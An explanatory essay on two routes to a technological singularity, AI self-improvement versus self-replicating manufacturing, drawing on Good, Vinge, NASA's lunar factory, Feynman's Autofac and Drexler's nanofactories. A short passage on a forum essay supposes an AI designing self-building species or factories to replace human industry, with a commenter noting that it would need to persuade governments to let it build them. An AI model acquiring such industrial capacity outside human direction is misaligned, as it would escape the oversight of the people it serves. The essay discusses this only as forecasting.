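# Fabrication first or AI first: two routes to a technological singularity and what each implies for forecasting

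## What the two routes are

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology improves so fast, and with so little human work, that people can no longer follow or steer the change. At present people use tools to make better tools, and the people set the pace. If a technology could improve itself, feedback could keep raising the pace, far beyond anything in economic history, until it reached a physical limit.

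The feedback could start in manufacturing, with machines that build more and better machines. This is the bottom-up route, which begins with the power to arrange matter. The feedback could also follow the top-down route, starting with artificial intelligence (AI) that designs better AI and then designs and directs the physical technology.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The classic argument behind the AI-first route comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence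 explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also expected the step from ordinary to superhuman ability to be short, because if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one.

Good's argument is about design. He says little about who would build the better machines once they are designed, apart from a passing remark that a machine could improve itself "by acquiring new equipment", which someone or something would have to supply.

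The word "singularity" is older than Good's paper. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history, though he appears to have meant ordinary technical progress. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) said the cause would be the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. These might be computers, networks together with their users, people closely linked to computers, or people with biologically improved brains. Vinge expected rapid change by analogy with the difference between animals and people. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He reasoned that minds able to run such trials much faster still would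 leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

Vinge also wrote that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He described how the singularity might fail to happen. If engineers could not automate the design work that further hardware progress needs, hardware would level off, and a golden age would follow that was also an end of progress. By this standard, a world full of self-copying factories but without superhuman intelligence has not had a singularity.

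In *The Six Epochs*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a period, rather than a single event, in which change becomes so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Progress will look vertical to people without enhanced minds, but Kurzweil insists that the growth rates will stay finite. He expects people to merge with their machines, and *The Singularity Is Near* gives the date as 2045. He doesn't choose between the two routes. In *Reinventing humanity*, he expects revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to overlap in the first half of the 21st century.

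### Three meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted these writers into three schools. Kurzweil belongs to "accelerating change", the view that technology speeds up because it feeds on itself. Vinge belongs to the "event horizon", the view that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind. Good belongs to the "intelligence explosion", the view that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of these views support one another but the strong versions conflict. If progress follows a smooth curve that a forecaster can extend to 2099, then the future after superhuman AI is predictable, and self-improving minds have not pushed progress off that curve.

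In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) had made much the same division, calling the parts Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account, but noticed that authors disagree about what accelerates. Good says it is intelligence, Kurzweil says computation per dollar, and the economist Robin Hanson says economic growth.

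"Singularity" can mean growth that is faster than exponential, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, or a limit to what people can predict. The last of these is the weakest. Bostrom argued that if nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. He thought some things were predictable, since the first superintelligences would probably have the values their makers gave them. Hanson, replying to Vinge in the same collection, rejected the comparison between people trying to understand a superintelligence and goldfish trying to understand people. Goldfish lack abstract thought, whereas people can use it to reason about minds unlike their own. He expected the future to become gradually harder to predict, with no point beyond which prediction is impossible. Even Kurzweil finds it difficult, "although not impossible", to see past the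 singularity.

### Doubling times

The doubling time of a growing stock, such as a number of robots or the efficiency of a piece of software, is the time it takes to double. If the doubling time stays constant, growth is exponential, and a stock that starts at 1 reaches 2^(t/T) after a time t, where T is the doubling time. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double every few days. For months the owner of the lake sees only small patches. Then seven more doublings, each taking as long as the earlier ones, multiply the pads by 128 and take them from less than 1 per cent of the surface to all of it.

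Growth is faster than exponential if the doubling time gets shorter. The table compares two stocks. The first doubles every year. The second also takes a year to double the first time, but each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Size of the stock | Years needed, constant doubling time | Years needed, doubling time halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
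| 8 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 128 | 7 | 1.984 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1.998 |

In the right-hand column the years add up as 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, a sum that never passes 2. The size at time t is 2/(2 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 2. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, the same kind of curve as 1/x near zero. No real stock could follow it to the end, because matter and energy would run out first. In a milder case, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so doubling times keep shrinking but the stock is finite at every date.

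Feedback does not guarantee a shrinking doubling time. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), J. Storrs Hall imagined 30,000 cognitive science researchers handing over their work to 30,000 AIs, each as able as one researcher. He assumed hardware and software would each improve at the pace of Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips, and got about 5 billion human equivalents after ten years. That is a doubling roughly every seven months. This is very fast, but the growth is only exponential, because the doubling time stays constant even as the AIs improve AI.

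Hanson suggested that it might be even slower, because people usually make the easiest improvements first and the remaining ones are harder. He observed that computers had made chip engineers far more productive for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because the design problems had grown along with the engineers' abilities. Whether the same would happen with AI depends on how much progress each additional unit of research effort produces.

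The distinction also matters for current usage. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the singularity had arrived, but he described the change as a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Ordinary exponential growth is not enough to count as a singularity under the growth meaning.

### The test between the routes

The two routes differ in which capacity machines first increase on their own, without human labour. On the bottom-up route, machines first multiply their capacity to make things, which means turning materials and energy into finished objects according to a plan, while people still do the hard thinking. On the top-down route, machines first raise their capacity to design, which means producing the plans, while people and ordinary factories still make the objects.

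"Increases itself" is the demanding part of the test. Machine tools have long cut parts for other machine tools, and circuit-design programs have helped people produce better computers for decades, but neither counts because people did the rest of the work. "Without human labour" can reasonably be read to mean that adding or removing human workers would no longer make much difference to the rate of growth, even if people still sometimes mend a pipe or sign an order. Vinge's schemes for making people cleverer, through interfaces or biology, fall outside the test because they still rely on human labour. Eden treats them as a separate kind of singularity.

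The top-down route could satisfy all three meanings. If it continues long enough, it leads to superhuman intelligence, and growth may follow from that. Vinge's limit to prediction would also apply, to the extent that it is correct.

The bottom-up route fits less well, because self-replication alone doesn't shorten doubling times. If a machine takes a year to build a copy of itself, the population doubles every year for as long as the inputs last, as in the constant column of the table. Doubling times shrink only if each generation builds its successors faster than the last one did, and that takes better designs. If people supply the designs, the speed of human thought limits how quickly growth can accelerate.

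Bostrom came to a similar view. He thought mature nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring very fast progress by the standards of the day, but no singularity, because the design problems in complex machines and medical instruments would be huge. It would be several years before most things were made with nanotechnology. Superintelligence without nanotechnology might still lead to a singularity, although it could not turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

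The bottom-up route could lead to superhuman intelligence only indirectly, if cheap fabrication made computing hardware so plentiful that AI followed. In a world of human minds and human designs, forecasters would have less time, but they could in principle understand everything there.

If we accept Vinge's definition of the singularity, there is therefore only one route, perhaps with a manufacturing boom before it. Both routes remain open under the growth definition, but the question is where the bottom-up route would get better designs.

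### Other uses of the same names

"Top-down" and "bottom-up" have no settled meaning in this subject. Hall uses them for two ways of arguing about a singularity caused by AI. He argues top-down from historical and economic precedents and bottom-up from the position of an individual AI.

A worse confusion comes from nanofabrication, the making of structures measured in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Nanowerk's *What is nanofabrication?* explains that top-down methods in this field start with a block of material and remove what is not wanted. The leading example is photolithography, which chipmakers use to pattern silicon with light. Bottom-up methods build from atoms and molecules. In self-assembly, the parts come together by themselves because of their shape, charge and other properties. In molecular assembly, which Nanowerk calls a vision and not yet even a theoretical concept, tiny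 machines would put molecules together as on a factory line.

That distinction is about how a process shapes matter, while the distinction between routes is about where the feedback starts. A technology can therefore be top-down in one sense and bottom-up in the other. Chip lithography, for example, is a top-down method of nanofabrication, but as a route to a singularity independent of AI it would be bottom-up, if it qualified at all. The molecular assembly that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed is bottom-up in both senses, which makes the two easy to confuse.

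### Nano, meso and macro

Size is a separate distinction. The nanoscale runs from about one nanometre to a hundred. It includes DNA origami, in which researchers fold strands of DNA into chosen shapes less than a hundred nanometres across. The meso-scale, whose limits are set by convention, runs from roughly a hundred nanometres to a few millimetres. Kurzweil's "nanobots" are meso-scale machines despite their name, since he imagines robots the size of blood cells, measured in microns (thousandths of a millimetre), with parts designed at the molecular level. Anything larger, such as a factory robot or a car, is macro-scale.

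One production line can span several bands. For example, the machines that print the most advanced chips are about as big as a bus but use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Neither route is tied to a single band either. Ordinary robots that built more ordinary robots without human labour would start a bottom-up singularity as surely as molecular machines would.

### Three hard cases

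If better chip lithography makes powerful AI possible and the AI then improves itself, the route is still top-down, even though fabrication improved first. People designed and built the lithography machines, so the capacity to make things grew a great deal without increasing itself. Vinge's own forecast described this route, since it relied on decades of steady progress in hardware.

The route is harder to classify once AI starts to automate the chip industry. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software loop, a chip-technology loop and a chip-production loop. It predicts that the software loop will be automated first and the chip-production loop last, because new factories take a long time to build. If that order holds, the route is top-down, even if the explosion needs all three loops. The classification would change if robots were building chip factories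 to human plans, without human labour, before any AI could improve AI.

The purest bottom-up case is a replicator that people design and ordinary software runs. The software is no more capable in the thousandth machine than in the first, so the capacity to make things feeds its own growth without increasing the capacity to design them. This is doubtful as a singularity, because copying alone never shortens the doubling time and produces what Vinge would call a glut of riches. The replicator puts the world on the bottom-up route, but growth will not become faster than exponential without some source of improvement.

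An AI might design a nanofactory, a device that would build products, including more nanofactories, out of molecules. Whether this route is top-down or bottom-up depends on how the AI became able to do so. If it did so by improving itself, the route is top-down, even if nanofactories then cause nearly all the visible change. But people might instead build a specialised program that is very good at molecular design and cannot improve itself. The nanofactory would then be the first technology able to increase its own capacity, and the route would be bottom-up.

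The distinction between the two routes depends largely on which kind of feedback begins first. Bostrom believed that superintelligence and nanotechnology would each lead to the other fairly soon. If the two kinds of feedback began within weeks of each other, their order would hardly matter.

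## How machines could make more machines, and why size matters

The bottom-up route needs a self-reproducing machine, which is a machine or set of machines that can make a working copy of itself from supplied inputs. Factories already make machines, but they need people to run them and other factories to supply their parts. John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that machine self-reproduction is logically possible, but whether engineers can build machines that reproduce without people or other factories is still an open question.

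### Von Neumann's constructor

Many people have thought that machines cannot reproduce. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the proceedings of a 1980 summer study, lists the usual arguments. One is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, since no number of cars could make the assembly line that built them. Another is that a machine would need a plan of itself. Since the plan is part of the machine, it would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on forever.

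Von Neumann answered both arguments by describing a machine in a reservoir of spare parts of about a dozen kinds. The machine has a constructor, A, which builds whatever an instruction describes. It has a copier, B, which duplicates any instruction without acting on it, and a controller, C, which starts A and B in turn. Suppose someone writes an instruction describing A, B and C together and puts it into the machine. Reproduction then takes three steps:

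1. C starts A, which follows the instruction, collects parts from the reservoir and builds a new A, B and C.
2. C starts B, which copies the instruction.
3. C puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

The instruction describes A, B and C but not itself, which avoids the regress. The machine both follows the instruction and copies it, much as living cells do with DNA. The constructor can also build something more complicated than itself if the instruction is long enough. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain level of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines at least as complex as themselves. He later worked out a rigorous version on an infinite grid, where each square has 29 possible states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours.

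He did little work on whether a line of such machines could improve from one generation to the next, which a shrinking doubling time would require. His machine is also supplied with its parts, and that can hide almost all the difficulty of reproduction. NASA's team gave the example of a robot that reproduces just by plugging a fuse into another robot, which someone else has already built complete except for the fuse.

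### The lunar factory

The same team then tried to design a machine that would start from soil. Their "seed" factory would weigh 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon. Unpacked, it would form a disc 120 metres across under a canopy of solar cells. Robots would dig up lunar soil and carry it to chemical plants, which would separate the useful elements. A fabrication section would cast parts from basalt, iron and aluminium and finish them with lasers. An assembly section would then turn the parts into more robots, chemical plants and solar cells.

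The team assumed that the seed would make its own weight in components in one working year, so the one-year doubling time was an input to the study and was not derived from the machinery. They estimated that this rate would require 63 to 146 tonnes of equipment and 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts of power. Because 100 tonnes fell inside the range, they considered the design tentatively feasible.

| Working years | Factories, if each builds its own copy | Factories, if all build the next one together |
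|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 83 |
| 10 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 18 | 131,072 | 36,865,517 |

If all the factories cooperate, N of them finish the next one in 1/N of a year, so reaching N factories takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years. For large N this sum is close to ln N + 0.58, so the number of factories grows about 2.7-fold each year and doubles in a little over eight months. NASA's team called this "fast exponential" growth, but it is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. After 18 years the factories would produce 3.7 billion tonnes a year, roughly the world's industrial output at the time.

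The team also proposed four phases of development on Earth, which are still useful for measuring progress. In Phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy has to do the same. In Phase B, the robot also assembles useful products. In Phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and must make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts. In Phase D, it receives only rock and soil.

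### Closure

The phases differ in closure, the share of its own parts, materials and operations that a self-reproducing system supplies. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) divides closure into matter, energy and information, meaning that the system has to make and assemble its parts, power the work and control it. The system must also make enough of each kind of part, and make them fast enough.

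Complete closure is possible in principle, because the world's factories and their workers can make everything the factories contain. It is harder to determine how small a closed system can be, and NASA's team said the minimum size was unknown.

A factory design might never close, meaning that the factory might never be able to make all of its own parts. Whenever engineers find a part that the factory cannot make, they add a machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own. Suppose each part requires, on average, m new parts. The total is then proportional to 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) if m is less than 1. With m at 0.5 the parts list doubles, and with m at 0.9 it grows tenfold. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. Designers can lower m by using few materials, few sizes of screw and machines that each do several jobs.

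The last few per cent of closure are the hardest to achieve. NASA's team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own structure. A factory built from 18 common elements needed 45 kilograms of soil for full closure. One that used the 84 elements of American industry needed 2,984 kilograms, because some of those elements are very rare on the Moon, and copying it could take a century or more. All the designs reached 90 per cent closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms. The team suggested that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

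This makes sense if the aim is a cheap lunar factory, but it eventually makes growth linear instead of exponential. A 100-tonne factory that makes 95 per cent of itself needs 5 tonnes of imports for each copy. If ships bring 50 tonnes a year, people can start at most ten new factories a year, however many already exist. With a doubling time of one year, the number goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and then to 26, 36 and 46. After 20 years there are 176 factories, whereas complete closure would have given about a million.

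A fixed supply V of imported parts allows V/((1 − c)M) new machines a year, where M is the mass of one machine and c is its closure. Raising c from 95 to 99 per cent allows five times as many new machines a year, but growth is still linear. If the supply grows, the number of machines can grow only as fast as the supply in the long run, even if the machines are nearly closed.

Closure by weight can also be misleading. Microchips weigh very little, but making a few ounces of them takes many tonnes of equipment, as the researcher George Friedman noted in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote. A factory could make 99 per cent of its own mass and still depend on the chip industry, one of the most complicated in the world.

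Some designers have tried to eliminate parts that are difficult to make. In a lunar design described in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Gregory Chirikjian's group replaced chips with relays and vacuum tubes, which are bulky but easy to make from lunar materials. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) starts from a list of materials available on the Moon and designs a machine around them, with 3D printers making the major components. Others propose raising closure gradually. The model in *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) starts with remotely operated equipment that can make only part of itself and works up to full closure, with as little as 12 tonnes landed on the Moon over about 20 years.

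### The Autofac

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman proposed a much smaller system for use on Earth. His Autofac is a metal shed one metre on each side and weighing about 50 kilograms. It contains a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a tool grinder, an oven for hardening steel, machines for rolling sheet and drawing wire, and attachments for winding motors and making ball bearings. An AI model in a distant data centre controls the robot, uses ordinary software for arithmetic, planning and tool paths, and asks a person for help when it gets stuck.

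To reproduce, the Autofac takes in a 60-kilogram package of castings, electronics and other parts. It builds a second shed against its own back door, fills it with tools over about a month, and leaves behind a can of scrap and used oil. Scaling from the American economy, Feynman estimates that the inputs would be 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including all the electronics.

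The doubling time comes from a short calculation. Feynman compared the price of machine tools with the price of the steel in them, treated the difference as labour, and concluded that a machinist would need about a year to build another machine shop. A professional machinist he asked gave a similar figure. He then made three adjustments:

- The Autofac's tools are a fifth of normal size, so they work five times as fast.
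- The robot never sleeps or rests, which makes it four times as fast again.
- The robot is clumsier than a person, which doubles the time.

One year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. A year has 52/5 = 10.4 doublings at that rate, so one Autofac would become 2^10.4, or about 1,350, in a year and more than a billion in three years. Feynman imagines the Autofacs on the barren parts of Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, with their own windmills and steel mills.

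Wear would slow growth only slightly. Dercuano, an online collection of notes on engineering, points out that a population of machines cannot grow if each lasts only long enough to make one copy, but that extra durability hardly matters once a machine lasts long enough to make several. Feynman expects each Autofac to make at least seven copies. If each stopped after seven, yearly growth would fall only from about 1,350-fold to 1,300-fold, though stopping after two would reduce it to about 150-fold.

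The labour estimate matters far more. In a later discussion of the Autofac, one commenter guessed that copying a machine shop would take about five years, even excluding electronics, high-speed steel and other parts the shop cannot realistically make. If that means five years of a machinist's work, Feynman's other factors give a doubling time of six months, and one Autofac becomes four in a year. His method relies on price, which is a rough guide to how long a robot would take to do the same work.

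Closure is a more serious problem. The Autofac has high closure by weight, especially once a steel mill supplies the steel. But a billion Autofacs would need a billion "starter packs" of electronics, copper wire, grinding wheels and other parts, at about a kilogram each. Because the population doubles every five weeks, people would have to deliver half of these packs in the last five weeks. They would also have to supply 3.6 kilograms of lubricant per machine, unless the Autofacs could make it from carbon dioxide. Commenters on Feynman's essay argued that most of the effort goes into the "vitamins", the parts a machine can't make for itself, and that making chips, plastics and lubricants would mean rebuilding much of the industrial economy.

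An Autofac would also have to import human help. One commenter had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining. The machines could run alone for six hours or more, but people still replaced cutting tools once or twice a shift, cleared tangled metal shavings and repeated measurements when a part was dirty. Feynman thought a robot with two arms could do these jobs. He also proposed adding each solution a person found to the shared software, so that no Autofac would need help with the same problem again. For this to work, requests for help per machine must fall faster than the number of machines rises, and Feynman admitted he could not prove that they would.

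### Why smaller machines reproduce faster

Feynman's factor of five for size follows from a general scaling law that applies when an engineer shrinks every part of a machine to a fraction s of its original length and the tools keep moving at the same speed.

- Each movement covers s times the distance, so each cycle takes s times as long.
- Each cycle processes s³ times as much material.
- The machine's output per hour is therefore s³/s = s² times the original.
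- The machine weighs s³ times as much, so its output per kilogram is s²/s³ = 1/s times the original.

A machine shrunk to a tenth of its length finishes each cycle in a tenth of the time. It makes a hundredth as much per hour but weighs a thousandth as much, so it processes its own weight in a tenth of the time. If nothing else changes, the doubling time also falls to a tenth.

Keeping the speed constant is reasonable for solid parts. A part that is a tenth the size in every dimension and stops in a tenth of the distance needs ten times the deceleration, but it weighs a thousandth as much, so the force is a hundredth as large. Its cross-section is also a hundredth as large, so the stress in the metal stays the same.

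This matters a lot when growth is exponential. By Feynman's figures, a full-sized robotic machine shop would weigh 6,250 kilograms and double in 25 weeks. The Autofac would start at less than a hundredth of that weight, but after a year there would be about 50 tonnes of Autofac, compared with 25 tonnes of machine shop. After two years there would be 50,000 tonnes of Autofac, compared with 100 tonnes of machine shop. Since small Autofacs could build larger ones, he concluded that it is best to do nearly all the copying at the smallest workable size and scale up at the end.

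If the same law held for an Autofac ten centimetres on each side, it would weigh 50 grams and reproduce in 3.5 days instead of 35. In a year, its population would double about 104 times and reach roughly half the mass of the Sun. The machines would run out of materials long before that, and they would also have faced several problems that the scaling law ignores.

A machine built at one-tenth scale has ten times as much surface for its volume, so friction, wear, oil films and static electricity matter more relative to the weight of its parts and the strength of its motors. Parts well under a millimetre across may be harder for a gripper to release than to pick up. Feynman acknowledges that electric motors get larger relative to the rest of the machine as it shrinks.

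Smaller parts have to be made more accurately, in proportion to their size. If a shaft in the one-metre Autofac has to be accurate to 10 micrometres, the same shaft in an Autofac a tenth the size has to be accurate to 1 micrometre. Feynman would have liked a smaller Autofac, but he stopped at one metre to avoid techniques that only watchmakers use.

The full-sized Autofac uses 3 kilowatts. A small one would use about 30 watts, so a thousand of them stacked in the same cubic metre would use 30 kilowatts. The stack would have to lose ten times as much heat through the same outer surface, so the machines would have to spread out or slow down. They would also need ten times as much power per kilogram. A solar panel takes around a year to produce the energy used to make it, so machines that doubled every few days could not rely on building such panels to power their growth.

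**Control.** Feynman expects an Autofac to carry out thousands of separate tasks in its life. A small one would have just as many tasks but make only 50 grams of machine, so each kilogram of new machinery would take a thousand times as many decisions. The AI would also have to make them ten times as fast.

Specialised parts such as cameras, radios and motor controllers do not automatically shrink with the lathe, and the one-kilogram starter pack would have to be cut to one gram. Some equipment stops working below a certain size. A small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly, so Feynman guesses that a steel mill has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time, enough for about 100 full-sized Autofacs.

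Smaller machines can therefore copy themselves faster, but larger ones can come closer to closure, making all their own parts. Jackson Wagner, replying to Feynman, argued for a unit a thousand times as large, with its own lubricant factory, better cutting tools and more kinds of alloy. It would need fewer imports, and container ships could still carry it easily. Feynman answered that a smaller machine would win by orders of magnitude through speed alone. This holds as long as the imports keep arriving. Once they run short, a larger machine that makes everything it needs and doubles every year will eventually overtake a small one that doubles every five weeks but depends on a fixed supply of chips.

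### What engineers have built

Meso-scale machines, between molecules and machine shops in size, would copy themselves much faster than an Autofac if the scaling law held. They would not need to place individual atoms, but nobody has yet built one that can make another.

The group closest to this idea is the Center for Bits and Atoms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Morphogenesis for the Design of Design* (2019), its director, Neil Gershenfeld, described a project to build an assembler that can make other assemblers from about 20 kinds of part. He took the idea from the ribosome, the structure in cells that builds proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid. A ribosome adds only about one amino acid a second, but a cell can contain a million ribosomes and a body trillions of cells, so the total rate is very high.

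Gershenfeld's parts also address the problem of precision. A child's Lego tower is more accurate than the child's hands because the bricks align one another. If an assembler's parts do the same, each step corrects small errors before they build up, and a machine can make a copy as accurate as itself. Using only 20 kinds of part would also make closure easier to achieve, since the list is far shorter than a machine shop's.

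In 2022 MIT News reported that the group had built robots and structures from the same small units, called voxels. Gershenfeld said then that a fully autonomous self-replicating system was still years away. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) describes a later robot, the MILAbot, which moves like an inchworm over the lattice it is building. Its main types of module are motorised joints, spacers, gripping feet and voxel carriers. Two of the robots can pass a voxel between them. The designers intend a MILAbot to assemble more MILAbots eventually, which would take it to NASA's Phase A. In *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (September 2026), Gershenfeld listed "self-reproducing robots" among his current projects.

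The MILAbot is also much larger than the meso-scale. It shows how a machine could assemble simple parts that correct its errors, but any gain in speed from shrinking those parts has yet to be achieved.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is starting from molecules. *Universal Fabricators Programme Thesis*, by Ivan Jayapurna, gives a planned budget of about £50 million. ARIA's *Universal Fabricators* page lists 11 funded teams, which will test whether proteins can assemble advanced inorganic and composite materials in processes that scale up. The programme is at an early stage. Success would widen the range of things biological machinery can make, but the intended products are materials, which cannot make more of the proteins that assembled them.

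| System | What it makes | What others must supply | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory (design) | Nearly all of its own structure from soil | Possibly chips, bearings and instruments | 90–95% suggested as economical, 100% possible in principle |
| Autofac (design) | Its own metal parts, later its steel | Electronics, lubricant, wire, some human help | About 92% by weight once it makes steel |
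| MILAbot (built) | Lattices, from ready-made voxels | All voxels and robot modules | None in parts, self-assembly still a goal |
| ARIA programme (under way) | Inorganic and composite materials | The proteins and everything around them | Not an aim of the programme |

### Would larger replicators do the work of nanotechnology?

Much of the debate about the bottom-up route has been about whether Drexler's diamond-like nanomachines are possible. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this hardly matters, because other replicators would have much the same practical effect. Its argument has three stages, each assuming less than the one before.

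The essay notes that there are so many possible molecular machines that a proof that none could work would have to be extremely general. Even if such a proof existed, and living cells were already the best machines possible at that scale, cells can still build large animals, some of which build power stations. DNA can store about 215 petabytes per gram, more than enough for the plans of a chip factory, so an AI might design a species that grew quickly from spores and then built industrial machinery by instinct. If engineering such a species is impossible too, self-copying robotic factories would still be enough to replace human industry, and the essay cites Feynman's five weeks to show how fast they might spread.

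A reader of the essay made the biological stage more specific. Small animals can double their numbers in one to three days on simple feed, so biological robots might do the same while AIs on ordinary computers controlled them remotely. Each robot would then not need to contain intelligence or complicated plans.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the growth of automated industry, replied that the proposal requires much more than animals have shown to be possible. Fruit flies breed quickly, but they are tiny and cannot do factory work. To do such work, either millions would have to join into a larger body without overheating, or each fly would need abilities no fly has ever had. Larger and more sophisticated animals generally take longer to reproduce. Defenders suggested that flies could carry microwave antennae and take orders from a central AI, but that would only solve the problem of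 controlling them.

Animals would also run short of food once they had consumed the biosphere, since they grow quickly partly by eating compounds that other organisms have already made. Plants depend less on other organisms. Duckweed, for example, can double in one to five days using light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. But duckweed makes only more duckweed, and a biological industry would also have to make metals and chips, which requires breaking down rock and takes much more energy.

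Robotic factories face fewer objections in principle, since human industry already does everything they would have to do, but there are objections about how we would get to them. One commenter asked why anyone should expect to go straight from no artificial replicator to one that outgrows civilisation. In between there would be a system that mostly copies itself but still buys processed inputs. Today's machine shops are already close to this, yet they spend little of their time making machine shops, because they can buy tools that the world economy makes faster than they could. Another commenter expected robotic factories to work, but thought people would notice them, because an AI that needed mines, factories and ships would have to persuade governments and investors to let it build them.

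The essay makes a persuasive case that the bottom-up route does not depend on Drexler's machines. Its argument about speed is weaker, because it takes the five-week doubling time of a machine that imports its electronics and applies it to one that needs nothing from people. A replicator that could do without human industry would have to include chip factories, steel mills and power plants, and the time needed to build them would count towards its doubling time.

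## Whether atomically precise manufacturing can work

Eric Drexler proposed a single process that could make nearly everything a factory contains, including the electronics that an Autofac would have to import. In atomically precise manufacturing, also called molecular manufacturing, machines guide molecules into position so that each new bond forms at a chosen site. Such a factory would make its own motors, gears and computers from simple chemicals, and Drexler calculated that it could copy itself in about an hour. If he is right, the bottom-up route could have a replicator with nearly complete closure and a doubling time about 800 times shorter than the Autofac's five weeks.

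### Drexler's proposal

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes an "assembler", a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, conveyors bring groups of atoms to the arm, and instructions on a tape control where the arm puts them. Drexler estimated its speed from enzymes, the fastest of which process almost a million molecules a second. An assembler and its equipment would contain about a billion atoms, so at a million atoms a second it would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes.

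Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes the book's claim that assemblers could bond atoms in "virtually any stable pattern". But Drexler also wrote that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

His technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), replaced the free-standing assembler with a factory that fits on a desk. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, explains that further study had shown tiny self-copying machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient. The factory would work in three steps:

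1. Sorting devices take small organic molecules from a solution and turn them the right way round.
2. Mills, which work like tiny production lines, press reactive molecules onto workpieces and build blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across.
3. Programmable arms join these blocks into larger ones, and larger arms join those, until the product is finished.

Drexler calls this convergent assembly. If every part consists of a thousand smaller parts, each stage makes parts about ten times as long as those from the stage before, and ten stages are enough to get from molecules to a car. The machines at each stage are larger and slower than those at the stage before. According to Freitas and Merkle, the example factory in *Nanosystems* has ten stages, weighs about a kilogram and makes a one-kilogram product about 20 centimetres across in about an hour. If it can make all its own components,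 it can copy itself in the same time.

The first page of *Nanosystems* lists the performance Drexler considered achievable. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reproduces the list, which includes these figures:

| Capability | Figure |
|---|---|
| Precision in positioning reactive molecules | about 0.1 nanometres |
| Operations per device | more than a million a second |
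| Time to assemble a one-kilogram object | less than 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) |
| Time for a production system to double its capital stock | less than 10,000 seconds |
| Computing | 10^16 instructions per second per watt |

A rough calculation suggests that the speed of the arms is not the weak point. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms. Placing them individually within an hour would take 1.4 × 10^16 arms, each placing a million atoms a second. The arm in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms, so the arms would weigh about a gram in total. If they worked a hundred times more slowly, the factory would need about 110 grams of arms, only a ninth of its weight.

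The proposal depends on four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

- Physics permits machines that build things by positioning molecules.
- Engineers can reach such machines from the tools they have now.
- The machines can keep errors rare enough.
- They can make products of useful size in useful amounts.

### Does physics permit it?

Living cells are the main evidence that atomically precise manufacturing can work. They contain ribosomes, which build proteins, as well as rotary motors, pumps and cables only nanometres across. In a 1981 paper, Drexler argued that engineers could design new proteins to make similar machinery. These protein machines could then build a second generation of machines, made of stiffer materials and able to work without water. He thought a sceptic would have to argue that people will never be able to design proteins, that proteins cannot form complex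 machines, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. Chemists can now design proteins, and cells are full of protein machines, so the remaining dispute is about the second generation.

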